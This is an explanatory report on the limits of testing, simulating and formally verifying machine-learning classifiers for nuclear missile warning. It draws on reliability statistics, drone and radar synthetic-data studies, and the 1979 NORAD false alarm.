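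Few programs stay unchanged for that long. A repair can introduce a new fault, so a tester can't simply add the clean days before a repair to those after it. This is a particular problem for neural networks, because retraining one to fix a single mistake can change how it responds to many other inputs.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related question of when a tester can stop looking for new kinds of failure. A classic estimate of the chance that the next trial reveals a new type of failure is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of trials. If testers have seen six types exactly once in 10,000 trials, that chance is about six in 10,000.

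But testers tend to check their results as they go and stop when the numbers look good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence bound. Li and colleagues construct a bound that stays valid however often testers check. On records of AI coding agents, it was tighter than the classic method's bounds. Its basic version requires test inputs drawn independently from the same mix of tasks the system will meet in use. Developers of coding software can approximate this by sampling real requests, but that isn't possible for warning software because there are no recorded nuclear attacks to sample.

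### The chance that an alarm is real

The earlier classifier example counted false alarms per launch, but counting them per day makes it easier to compare peacetime with a crisis. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it gives one false alarm every ten years. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true chance of an attack.

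In a million days there would be about one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 274 false alarms. The chance that any particular alarm is real would therefore be 0.99 divided by 274.99, or about 0.4 per cent.

The detection rate has little effect on this figure, which would still be about 0.3 per cent at 90 per cent detection. The chance of an attack and the false alarm rate matter far more, and both could rise in a crisis. False alarms might increase, for example, because there are more missile tests and exercises to misread or because someone interferes with the sensors. The table keeps detection at 99 per cent and varies the other two inputs.

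| Situation | Daily chance of attack | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | One in ten years | 0.4% |
| Serious tension | 1 in 10,000 | One in ten years | 27% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | One in ten years | 78% |
| Crisis with more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | One a year | 27% |
| Crisis with many more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | One a month | 3% |

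The same alarm from the same software could be almost certainly false one month and probably real another. The chance of attack is a political judgement that testing cannot provide. Tests can estimate the false alarm rate, but mostly for peacetime, and the last three rows show how much depends on the rate in a crisis.

The peacetime row also implies that, without other evidence, an alarm would be as likely real as false only if false alarms came about once in 2,700 years. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating a rate that low would take more than 8,000 years without a false alarm.

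### The limits of testing very reliable software

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system required to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

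Redundancy could help if errors are independent. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. The system then fails only when at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version had an independent failure rate of one in a million, the system's rate would be about three in a trillion. The same reasoning makes two independent sensors attractive in missile warning.

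But independence is very hard to demonstrate. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli discuss, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

More reliable programs make the problem worse, because shared failures become too rare to observe. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and a shared failure occurs once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably never see one. If they then assumed that the versions fail independently, they would underestimate the system's failure rate several hundredfold.

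Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then watches it run for some period without failing. The observer should give it only a 50:50 chance of lasting for another period of the same length. To give a program even odds of running for a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to have already seen it do so for a billion hours.

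Littlewood and Strigini also looked at test records from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the program's expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Testers find the common faults first, so each further gain in reliability takes longer. They also warned that reliability in one environment does not predict reliability in another.

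Butler and Finelli found one exception. Software may be testable to very high standards if it receives few inputs and testers can run it much faster than real time. In their example, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A classifier that judges a handful of launches a day is closer to this case than an autopilot is. On today's computers, running 30,000 or even 30 million simulated launches should not be the main obstacle.

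In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their earlier argument and accepted that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. They thought the main doubts had therefore moved to the test setup and to the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each output is correct. In simulated missile warning, the oracle is fairly easy to build because the engineers know which launches they created as attacks. It is harder to know whether a simulated launch gives the software the same input as a real one would.

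Littlewood and Strigini also denied setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. In slides, Strigini (2025) argues that when formal reasoning exposes a reliability claim as outlandish, a more modest one may still be supportable. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-critical electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

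Research on self-driving cars faces the same problem. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) surveys methods for estimating how often these cars fail and repeatedly finds that these methods need extensive mileage. Some researchers reduce the mileage needed by adding prior evidence about the car, with safeguards against optimism. Car companies can collect mileage on real roads, but developers of nuclear command systems have no recorded attacks to test against.

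Existing data could plausibly support a modest claim about a warning classifier, such as that it raises false alarms on fewer than one in 1,000 peacetime launches of familiar types. No data can yet support a similar claim about its ability to detect a large attack.

### Why a million simulated trials may be worth a hundred

The 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials, but simulated trials usually come from the same simulator and so share its mistakes. If the simulator makes every rocket plume slightly too bright, a classifier that misses dim plumes could pass every test.

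Score each trial 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With *n* independent trials, the uncertainty in the average score, which statisticians measure as its variance, shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. If every pair of trials has a correlation *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The trials are then worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.01, a million trials provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. The first 10,000 already provide as much as 99, so the other 990,000 add almost nothing. However many trials the engineers run, the equivalent number of independent trials can never exceed 1/*r*.

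Applying the 3/*n* rule to these 100 trials gives a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, compared with up to three in a million for a million independent trials. This is only a rough guide, since the formula describes uncertainty in an average and not the chance of a run with no failures. The value of *r* is also an assumption, because engineers would need real attacks for comparison to measure how far a simulator's errors carry over from one simulated attack to the next.

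Real data can be correlated as well. Infrared images of the same plume, for example, are not independent trials. The roughly 200 missiles that Iran fired in October 2024 probably amount to far fewer than 200 independent trials, because many were of similar types and flew on the same night through similar weather.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why software failures come in clusters. A program's inputs can drift into a region it handles badly and stay there. One error can corrupt the program's internal state and cause more errors. The program's operating conditions can also become steadily more stressful, as they would in a nuclear crisis.

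Assuming that tests are statistically independent doesn't always do harm, according to Salako and Zhao. But they warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that, in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between tests could lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims".

Salako and Zhao also found cases where a clean record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. A few isolated failures are evidence that failures do not cluster. A system that works well until conditions change, and then fails repeatedly, would also have a clean record before the change.

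### Distribution shift, and rivals who cause it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Saltini describes an invented scenario, set in 2029, in which an American warning model has a perfect record of detecting test launches. During a war over Taiwan, the model reports a nonexistent barrage of missiles from Chinese submarines, perhaps because a routine submarine drill coincided with strange atmospheric conditions. The United States launches a counterattack. The model's record does not rule out such an error, because that record came from peacetime tests.

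Some shifts happen without any enemy action. In October 2026 the Space Force announced that it had retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, a 1970s design, as it prepared to field a new warning network (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). Recordings from the old satellites may still be useful, but a new sensor can record the same launch differently, at other wavelengths, in sharper images or with different noise.

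Testers can correct for a shift if they know what it is. Suppose a classifier fails on 0.1 per cent of single launches and 5 per cent of group launches. If 90 per cent of the test cases are single launches, its overall failure rate is about 0.6 per cent. If engineers expect 80 per cent of launches in a war to come in groups, they can reweight the same results and get about 4 per cent. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* uses this kind of reweighting, and Li and colleagues extend their stopping rule to known shifts. But reweighting needs some results for every type of launch, so it cannot account for an unknown decoy.

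Rivals have good reason to create this kind of shift. If a classifier fails on one flight pattern in 10,000, random testing will rarely reveal the weakness. A rival that discovers the pattern can use it for every missile in an attack, which would bring the failure rate close to 100 per cent. The 3/*n* bound applies only to inputs that arrive at random, so it does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

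A rival could change how its missiles fly, add decoys, or jam or destroy a radar. Saltini also warns of evasion attacks, which exploit flaws in a finished model, and of data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data so that the model learns the wrong patterns.

Damage to sensors is a particular problem for a system that requires several of them to agree. Nuño and Standley, who write about detecting nuclear explosions, describe a "silent sensor syndrome", in which requiring more sensors to agree makes the system less likely to report a real event. In missile warning, if a satellite and a radar must both detect an attack, an attacker may need to disable only one of them to block a warning. A test with every sensor working would not reveal this weakness.

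A nuclear rival would probably not want to fake a full-scale attack, because the other side might launch in response, but smaller deceptions could be useful. Nuño and Standley suggest that an enemy could secretly cause false alarms until operators become reluctant to declare an emergency, or persuade them that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere was a meteorite. In the illustrative table, raising false alarms from one in ten years to one a month cuts the chance that a crisis alarm is real from 78 per cent to 3 per cent. Operators who had noticed the trend would have good reason to doubt the next alarm, even if it was real.

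## How are simulated attacks made, and how are they checked?

To simulate a missile attack, engineers decide what the enemy launches, calculate each missile's path, work out how much heat its exhaust gives off and how much of that heat gets through the air, and convert the result into the data a sensor would send. States keep their attack simulators secret, but the physics is public, and so is research on similar simulators for drones, vehicles and gas plumes.

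### From an enemy's plan to a sensor's data

The enemy's plan involves the most guesswork. Engineers have to choose how many missiles the enemy launches, of which types, from where, in what order and with which decoys. A mistake in these choices can leave whole kinds of attack out of the training data. Intelligence agencies can count silos and watch test flights, but they can't measure a plan that the enemy could change on the day of the attack. In the United States, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, runs a joint programme with the Defense Intelligence Agency to supply this kind of information. The programme managed 130 intelligence analysis projects and provided data to help accredit simulated enemy weapons, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

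Engineers can accurately calculate a ballistic missile's path after its engine stops, because gravity and air resistance then determine where it goes. A hypersonic missile's path is harder to simulate because the missile can change course in mid-flight, so engineers have to guess how the enemy would steer it. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) describes this ability to change course.

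A ballistic missile's target can be unclear early in its flight. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and one seemed to be heading for the United States. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, uses the term "threat fan" for the range of places where such a missile might land. If simulated missiles don't reproduce this uncertainty, the classifier may learn to be overconfident early in a flight.

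Some of the data on exhaust heat comes from experiments. *Survey of CO2 radiation experimental data* (2020) describes one in which researchers recorded the infrared brightness and spectrum of a liquid-fuel engine's plume at more than 2,000 kelvin. But engineers can't put an enemy's engine on a test stand, so they have to estimate its heat from similar engines and from satellite recordings of test launches. They also have to calculate how the hot gas spreads. *Ash plume properties retrieved from infrared images* (2014) similarly combines laboratory data on material properties with a fluid-flow model of how gas and particles are distributed in a volcanic plume. If the simulated plumes are all smooth and evenly hot, the classifier may learn to rely on those features and miss real plumes.

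The air absorbs some of the heat, and clouds, land and sunlight add more. Engineers can avoid simulating this background by adding artificial targets to real images. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists public datasets made this way from satellite infrared images. *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing* (2026) used two different atmospheric models to simulate methane plumes, then inserted them into real satellite data. No one has recorded the background of a nuclear war, though, so engineers would have to guess the effect of smoke, fires and nuclear explosions.

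Background errors matter because a model can learn the background instead of the target. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) tested this on real radar images. With the vehicle removed, a network still identified it correctly 63.3 per cent of the time. In tests on a different kind of scene, removing the background raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. A warning classifier could make the same mistake if, say, every simulated attack took place under a clear sky.

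Engineers can measure their own sensor's sensitivity, blur and noise before launch and recheck them in orbit. They know less about how it would respond to hundreds of bright plumes at once, or to radiation from a nuclear explosion. If the simulated images are too clean, the classifier won't learn to handle the degraded images the sensor might produce under those conditions.

Finally, the data has to reach the people and computers that use it. Engineers can record delays and lost messages in peacetime, but they have to guess which ground stations and cables would survive an attack. If the data always arrives complete and on time in training, the classifier may not learn the difference between a radar that detects no missiles and one that has stopped reporting.

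### Errors that multiply and errors that cancel

Leaving out the background, a sensor's reading of a plume is roughly a product:

reading = plume brightness × share of the heat that gets through the air × sensor sensitivity

If the simulator overestimates each of these by 10 per cent, its reading is 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33 times the true one. A classifier trained on such readings might miss real plumes because they look too dim.

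Errors can also cancel, which makes them harder to find. If the simulated exhaust is 25 per cent too bright but the simulated air lets through 20 per cent too little heat, the reading soon after lift-off is correct (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). As the missile climbs above most of the atmosphere, the error in the simulated air stops affecting the reading, which becomes 25 per cent too high. Engineers who compared only the first minute of the simulation with a real launch would approve a faulty simulator.

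### Verification, validation and accreditation

Militaries have formal procedures for deciding whether to trust a simulation. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a public manual for checking simulations used in place of live tests. It covers American weapons and military systems in general and specifically mentions missile defence.

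Verification and validation work for a simulation much as they do for a classifier. Engineers might verify that a simulated missile with its engine off follows the path the equations of motion predict, and then validate the simulation by comparing it with real launches. Accreditation is the official decision that the simulation is good enough for a stated purpose.

Under the manual, the agency that runs the operational tests makes this decision. It sets the criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept. The simulation's manager then writes a plan that lists which outputs to compare with live data, such as a plume's brightness 30 seconds after launch, and under what conditions. The plan must also describe any important conditions the comparison leaves out.

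A simulator is accredited only for a specific use and set of conditions. Accreditation for simulating single launches from known test ranges does not cover a mass attack from submarines. Training a classifier and testing a radar also require separate accreditation, because a flaw too small to affect a radar test could still cause a classifier to make errors.

The manual forbids engineers from validating a simulation with the same data they used to build it. If they have recordings of 40 missile tests, they might use 30 to tune the simulator and keep 10 to check it. If they find an error and use those 10 to fix it, they need new recordings to validate the repaired version, so rare data can run out quickly.

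Reports must also estimate random errors, which shrink as the number of samples grows, separately from systematic errors, which do not. This distinction is why, in the earlier calculation, a million simulated trials gave only about as much information as a hundred independent ones.

A simulation is hardest to check when no one has recorded what it simulates. The manual's suggestions include varying the inputs to see which ones matter, comparing the simulation with a more detailed one, and asking experts to review it. Engineers may also use physical laws to extend results from recorded conditions to unrecorded ones, provided they estimate the extra uncertainty. They can also split the simulation into parts and validate each part and the connections between them. This would catch the cancelling errors in the example above, because engineers would check the exhaust and the air separately.

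Validation by parts works fairly well for a simulated missile attack. Engineers can check the simulated exhaust against engine tests, the simulated air against weather measurements and the sensor in a laboratory. They have no comparable test for the enemy's plan. According to the manual, a lack of live data may sometimes prevent accreditation. Applied strictly, its rules might let a state accredit the physics of a simulated mass attack, but the state would have little basis for accrediting the number, timing and mix of missiles.

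According to the manual, models that are each accredited can still give wrong results when connected if they rest on different assumptions. For example, one model might output a missile's position at the moment of detection, while the next is designed to use its position when the message arrives.

American practice does not yet meet these rules. DOT&E listed the lack of an adequate, accredited set of linked simulations among the top five challenges for missile defence in fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and the need was still on its list in 2025. Missile defence also includes interceptors, so this is not an assessment of missile warning, but tests of both require simulated enemy missiles. Sherman (2025) reported in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap* that the Missile Defense Agency was withdrawing money from a simulation project even as DOT&E warned of gaps. Government auditors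 later found that cuts at DOT&E made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

The rules for machine learning are less complete. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.61* (2024), the instruction above the manual, covers both simulations and the data that goes with them. But the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) leaves detailed treatment of accrediting data and models to later editions. This gap matters because the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* page says the Pentagon expects to rely more on simulation to test AI.

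### Real launches and real hardware

A real launch is most useful for checking a simulator if engineers predict the sensor readings first. Before a missile test or an announced space launch, they can run the simulator and record its predicted readings for each sensor, then compare these with the actual readings afterward. The American manual calls for repeated cycles of prediction, live testing and refinement. If engineers run the simulator only after the launch, they can adjust its settings until the results fit, so a good match is much weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate.

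Wars can provide data too. DOT&E lists operations during the 12-day war of June 2025 among the events in which the Missile Defense Agency demonstrated new capabilities. Although the missiles had shorter ranges, such data is valuable because the enemy chose the timing and targets.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers also feed signals from simulated missiles into the same receivers, processors and displays the military would use. This can reveal, for example, that a processor falls behind when it has to follow 300 tracks at once, a problem that a software copy running on a faster computer might hide. Tests with real operators would show whether they notice when a sensor drops out. Neither kind of test shows whether the simulated missiles resemble the enemy's.

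### How models trained on simulations perform on real data

The best public measurements come from stand-ins for classified warning systems, mainly heat cameras that look for drones and radars that identify vehicles. Studies of these systems show how simulations fail and which remedies help, but their percentages are not estimates of how well a missile warning system would work.

In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) created 20,000 artificial thermal images of drones. They trained several detectors on the artificial images alone, on 100 real images alone, or on the artificial images and then the real ones. They tested every detector on 3,000 other real images and scored it from 0 to 1 on how reliably it found the drones and how closely it outlined them.

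Their best type of detector scored 0.463 when trained on only artificial images and 0.698 when trained on only the 100 real ones. Trained on both, it scored 0.713, but the small gain over real images alone could be chance, since the researchers did not repeat the training runs. It found about 80 per cent of the drones when trained on only artificial images, compared with 93 per cent when trained on only real ones. But one older type of detector learned almost nothing from the 100 real images and did better with the artificial ones.

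Liiv and colleagues also looked for the causes. The artificial drones were almost uniform in brightness, while real drones have hot and cool parts, and sharp changes in brightness within the target varied more than four times as much in the real images. Real cameras also adjust their contrast to each scene, but the simulation did not. The artificial backgrounds were too detailed, since real landscapes often fade to a dull grey in infrared. An image generator made these backgrounds without modelling the physics of heat, so a military simulator should produce more realistic ones.

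Radar researchers have tested simulations based more closely on physics. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, compared two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa. They gave both the same 3D models of ten military vehicles, trained the same kind of network on each simulator's images, and tested it on MSTAR, a public collection of real radar images. Accuracy was 80.6 per cent with MOCEM and 86.4 per cent with Salsa. The simulators differed only in how they calculated the radar's reflections, and that difference changed accuracy by almost six percentage points.

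*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) then studied one such detail, the radar waves that bounce between a vehicle and the ground. Without these reflections, accuracy on the real images was 77.9 per cent. Reflections from perfectly flat ground raised it only to 79.4 per cent, while reflections from rough ground raised it to between 82.3 and 86.4 per cent, depending on the type of roughness.

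| Study | Training data | Result on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Liiv and colleagues (drones) | 20,000 artificial images | 0.463 |
| | 100 real images | 0.698 |
| | Both | 0.713 |
| Camus and colleagues, 2025 (vehicles) | MOCEM simulator | 80.6% |
| | Salsa simulator | 86.4% |
| | Both simulators | 87.9% |
| Camus and colleagues, 2026 (vehicles) | Salsa without ground reflections | 77.9% |
| | Salsa with one type of rough ground | 82.3% to 86.4% |
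| | Salsa with nine types of rough ground | 86.5% |

Tests on simulated images can hide much of this gap. In the 2026 study, the networks trained on all nine types of ground got about 94 per cent right on new simulated images but only about 87 per cent on real ones. The error rate was roughly twice as high on real images, even though Camus and colleagues had distorted the simulated test images to imitate the difference between simulation and reality.

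The gap also depends on how much the engineers know about the target. Camus and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks trained on simulated images reached almost 95 per cent accuracy on real ones. Those simulations used detailed information about the vehicles in the test to copy them closely. In slightly less favourable conditions, accuracy fell to 66 per cent. A state simulating a rival's newest missile would probably know less about it than the makers of that dataset knew about their vehicles.

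Not all of the gap between synthetic and real data comes from simulation. Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, found that infrared detectors generalise poorly from one dataset to another. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) treats the gap as one case of this wider problem, and lists the sensor, the background and the object's appearance among its causes.

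### What narrows the gap

Adding a little real data helped the drone detectors most, but no state can collect 100 real images of a mass nuclear attack. A state could add recordings of single launches, which would at least train the classifier on real plumes and sensor noise.

Engineers can vary the assumptions in a simulation without a recording of a real attack. In the vehicle study, the researchers had to test on the real images to tell which type of ground worked best. Networks trained on a mix of all nine types scored 86.5 per cent, as high as those trained on the best single type, and this didn't require knowing which type was best. Engineers simulating an attack could likewise vary the number of missiles, their spacing, the brightness of the plumes and the loss of sensors, instead of using a single best guess.

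The variations have to cover the conditions that matter. If a simulator has no ground reflections, engineers can't vary them, and its output won't show what is missing. Adding more variations alone doesn't help much either. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* found that accuracy depended on how far a test angle was from the nearest training angle, not on how many angles the training data contained.

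Using more than one simulator also helps. Camus and colleagues reached 87.9 per cent by training on images from two simulators. But a state may gain more by having one team generate the training data with one simulator and a second team generate the test data with another. If a classifier does well on the first team's attacks and badly on the second's, at least one simulator is wrong or the classifier has learned something too narrow.

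Separate simulators can still share mistakes. The same company developed MOCEM and Salsa, and in the experiment they used the same 3D models and much of the same physics. Two missile simulators that rely on the same intelligence report would give matching results for a decoy even if the report were wrong. The check would be stronger if the teams used different sources and software, and if the people who train the classifier couldn't see the test data. Camus and colleagues did something similar with a second set of real radar images, which their team never saw. They report results similar to those on MSTAR, which is good evidence that they had not simply tuned their method to one public dataset.

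### The NORAD false alarm of November 1979

Simulated attacks can also cause false alarms directly. On 9 November 1979 the screens at the American warning centre showed a full-scale Soviet attack, although satellites and radars had detected no missiles. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a display with all the signs of an attack on nuclear command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, an officer woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, who was about to call President Jimmy Carter when he learned that the alarm was false.

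GAO found that data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers by mistake. NORAD set up its own review board, similar to an aircraft accident board, and spent about four months on tests and analysis. In a letter introducing the board's report, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that the final test took place on 14 February 1980 and that the investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. Hartinger left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

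The official findings establish that simulated data reached the live system, which treated it as real. Later accounts are often more definite about how this happened. UPI (2019), for example, blames a lieutenant colonel who accidentally loaded a war games tape into the warning system. That may be right, but Hartinger's letter does not support so much certainty.

The data was convincing because its makers wanted a realistic test. But the more closely a simulated attack resembles a real one, the more dangerous it is if it gets outside the test.

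### Keeping simulated attacks out of live systems

NORAD's main remedy was a separate $16 million test centre in Colorado Springs. Its computers did the same job as those in the underground command post, so engineers could develop and stress-test software without using the live system. GAO expected this to prevent a repeat of the 1979 error.

A separate test centre can prevent false warnings only from tests of the equipment it copies. In March 1980, before NORAD had the new centre, engineers were running simulation tapes at a new west coast radar that was not yet in service. The system processed one simulated target as real, and about a minute later NORAD convened a conference to assess the warning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) memo records that staff had followed the simulation procedures exactly, so the procedures were evidently not enough while simulated data could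 still reach the people on duty.

The faulty chip of June 1980 also led NORAD to start checking its communication lines with test messages that were not formatted as warnings. NORAD also added a display of what it was sending to other command posts.

Engineers need realistic attacks to test a classifier, so they can't always change the format of the simulated records. They can instead attach a label to every simulated record and program the live system to reject anything with that label. They must keep the label out of the classifier's input, or it could classify records by the label instead of the launch data. Running simulations on separate computers is a safer first barrier, because a label can get lost when someone copies or converts a file.

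With machine learning, the same mistake can also happen more slowly. If engineers store a simulated attack without its label, a later team might train a new classifier on it as a real event. They might also use it to validate the simulator that produced it, which would pass because it was being compared with its own output. Recording where each piece of data came from, as the Pentagon's 2026 notice requires for software outputs, would help prevent both errors.

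### Validation methods two states could compare

Two nuclear rivals could discuss much of this without sharing their simulated attacks, which might reveal what their sensors can see. The most useful topic may be what each side does when it has no live data. One state could ask whether the other validates its simulator part by part, who has the authority to refuse to accredit it, and whether anyone has refused. A state with no procedure for refusing would then have a reason to create one.

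The two sides could also compare how they keep training and test data separate. Each could explain whether it reserves data from some real launches for validation, whether different teams build the training and test simulators, and whether those teams rely on the same intelligence. They could exchange lists of the assumptions they vary, without giving the values. If one side varied the number of missiles but never simulated the loss of a radar, the other could point out the omission.

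Safeguards against a repeat of the 1979 false alarm would be an easier place to start, because both sides have an obvious interest in them and the American failures and remedies are already public. Each side could describe how it isolates test computers, labels simulated records and checks that live systems reject those records.

In a practical exercise, the two sides could use a public dataset such as MSTAR. Each would simulate the same vehicles, train a classifier and predict its accuracy. A neutral team would then test the classifiers on real images that neither side had seen. The useful result would be the difference between predicted and actual accuracy. A state that expected 94 per cent and got 87 would learn that its validation methods overestimated accuracy.

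## Can mathematical proof or other evidence make up for missing data, and does it work for language models and agents?

Testing checks a neural network on a list of inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that the network meets a requirement for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has recorded or simulated. That makes verification attractive for missile warning, but a proof covers only requirements that engineers can state precisely, and nobody can state precisely what a nuclear attack would look like.

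### Proving a property of a tiny network

Engineers often want to prove that small changes in the input won't change the network's answer. Consider an invented network with two inputs, a plume's brightness *x* and its rate of climb *y*, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two neurons, the units that do a network's arithmetic:

*A* = max(0, *x* − *y*)

*B* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 0.5)

The network's score is *B* − *A*. A positive score means an attack, and any other score means a space launch.

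For a missile launch with *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.4, *A* is 0.2, *B* is 0.5 and the score is 0.3, so the network reports an attack. Suppose the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 on each input. The engineers want to prove that no error within this limit changes the answer.

The quick method calculates the limits of each neuron separately. With *x* between 0.5 and 0.7 and *y* between 0.3 and 0.5, *A* lies between 0 and 0.4, and *B* between 0.3 and 0.7. Combining these limits gives a lowest score of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the method can't rule out a change of class. But that score is impossible, because *B* is 0.3 only when *x* is 0.5, and *A* is 0.4 only when *x* is 0.7.

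An exact method keeps track of the link between the neurons. Neither expression falls below zero anywhere in this range, so the score is:

(*x* + *y* − 0.5) − (*x* − *y*) = 2*y* − 0.5

The lowest *y* is 0.3, which gives a positive score of 0.1, so the network reports an attack for every input in the range. If the sensor error could reach 0.2, the property would fail, because *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.2 give a score of −0.1. The engineers would then have a specific input to investigate.

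Larger networks are harder to verify because each neuron may be active or stuck at zero, and an exact method may have to consider both cases. With 300 neurons there are 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verification tools rule out huge groups of combinations at once.

### From collision avoidance to networks in 2026

The best-known early success came from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises uncrewed aircraft whether to turn and how sharply. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totalling less than 3 megabytes, to replace an early version's table of more than 2 gigabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked these networks, which had 300 neurons each, against ten properties. One was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The researchers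 proved several of the properties, found counterexamples to others and sometimes ran out of computing time.

These networks were well suited to proof because each had only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and the requirements came from simple geometry.

Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. Their annual competition has included an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable weights, although the tools were tested on it only for very small changes to the image. Verification is harder for larger networks and also for wider ranges of inputs, because a wider range leaves more neurons that could be either active or inactive.

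In 2026, engineers could probably prove useful properties of a warning classifier that works from a few dozen measurements, such as speed and brightness. They could prove much less about a network that takes whole infrared images as input, mainly that it tolerates small disturbances. The available proof tools are far from able to handle large language models.

A method that needs less computation gives a statistical guarantee for bigger networks. Engineers run the network on many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and take the most common answer. With this method, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) guaranteed correct answers for 49 per cent of the images in a standard photograph collection, even if the images were changed slightly.

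Even an exact proof about a neural network may not hold when the network runs on a computer, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and the computer rounds its numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited this rounding to find inputs that fooled networks a verification tool had passed as safe.

### A proof is only as good as its requirement

The proof for the tiny network establishes that its answer is stable throughout the range, but the engineers need another source to know whether that answer is correct. If the recorded launch had been a satellite launch, the proof would be just as valid, and it would show that the network gives the wrong answer throughout the range.

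They also have to choose the range. If they draw it around simulated attacks, a real attack with an unknown decoy may fall outside it. They could instead require an alarm whenever more than 50 missiles rise from known silo fields, but that rule would not cover a single missile from a submarine. These choices rest on the same intelligence as the simulated attacks, so a proof can't correct a mistake in that intelligence.

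Andrew Fishberg, a doctoral student in robotics at MIT, argues for formal verification in NC3 in *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the think tank CSIS. He argues that good average performance is not enough for nuclear systems and that decision-makers need guarantees about the worst case. His model is civil engineering. Engineers work out what a bridge must carry and calculate that the design will hold, instead of loading the bridge until it collapses. They then inspect the finished bridge to check that their assumptions still apply.

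This approach reduces retesting when parts change. If a proof assumes only that a sensor is accurate to within 0.1, engineers who replace the sensor can test the new one against that assumption without retesting the whole system. Fishberg also accepts the main weakness, which is that a proof doesn't cover dangers the designers overlooked, just as a bridge whose designers forgot about earthquakes is unsafe however good their calculations are.

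Fishberg sorts AI in NC3 into six levels, adapted from a scale for self-driving cars. Level 0 is the threshold-based signal processing in use since the early Cold War, and Level 1 applies machine learning to sensor data. Level 2 summarises information, Level 3 recommends strategies, and Level 4 gathers its own information and recommends actions for a human to approve. Level 5 would launch weapons without human involvement. Fishberg thinks only Level 1 combines modern machine learning with strong formal guarantees, because its inputs and requirements are numerical.

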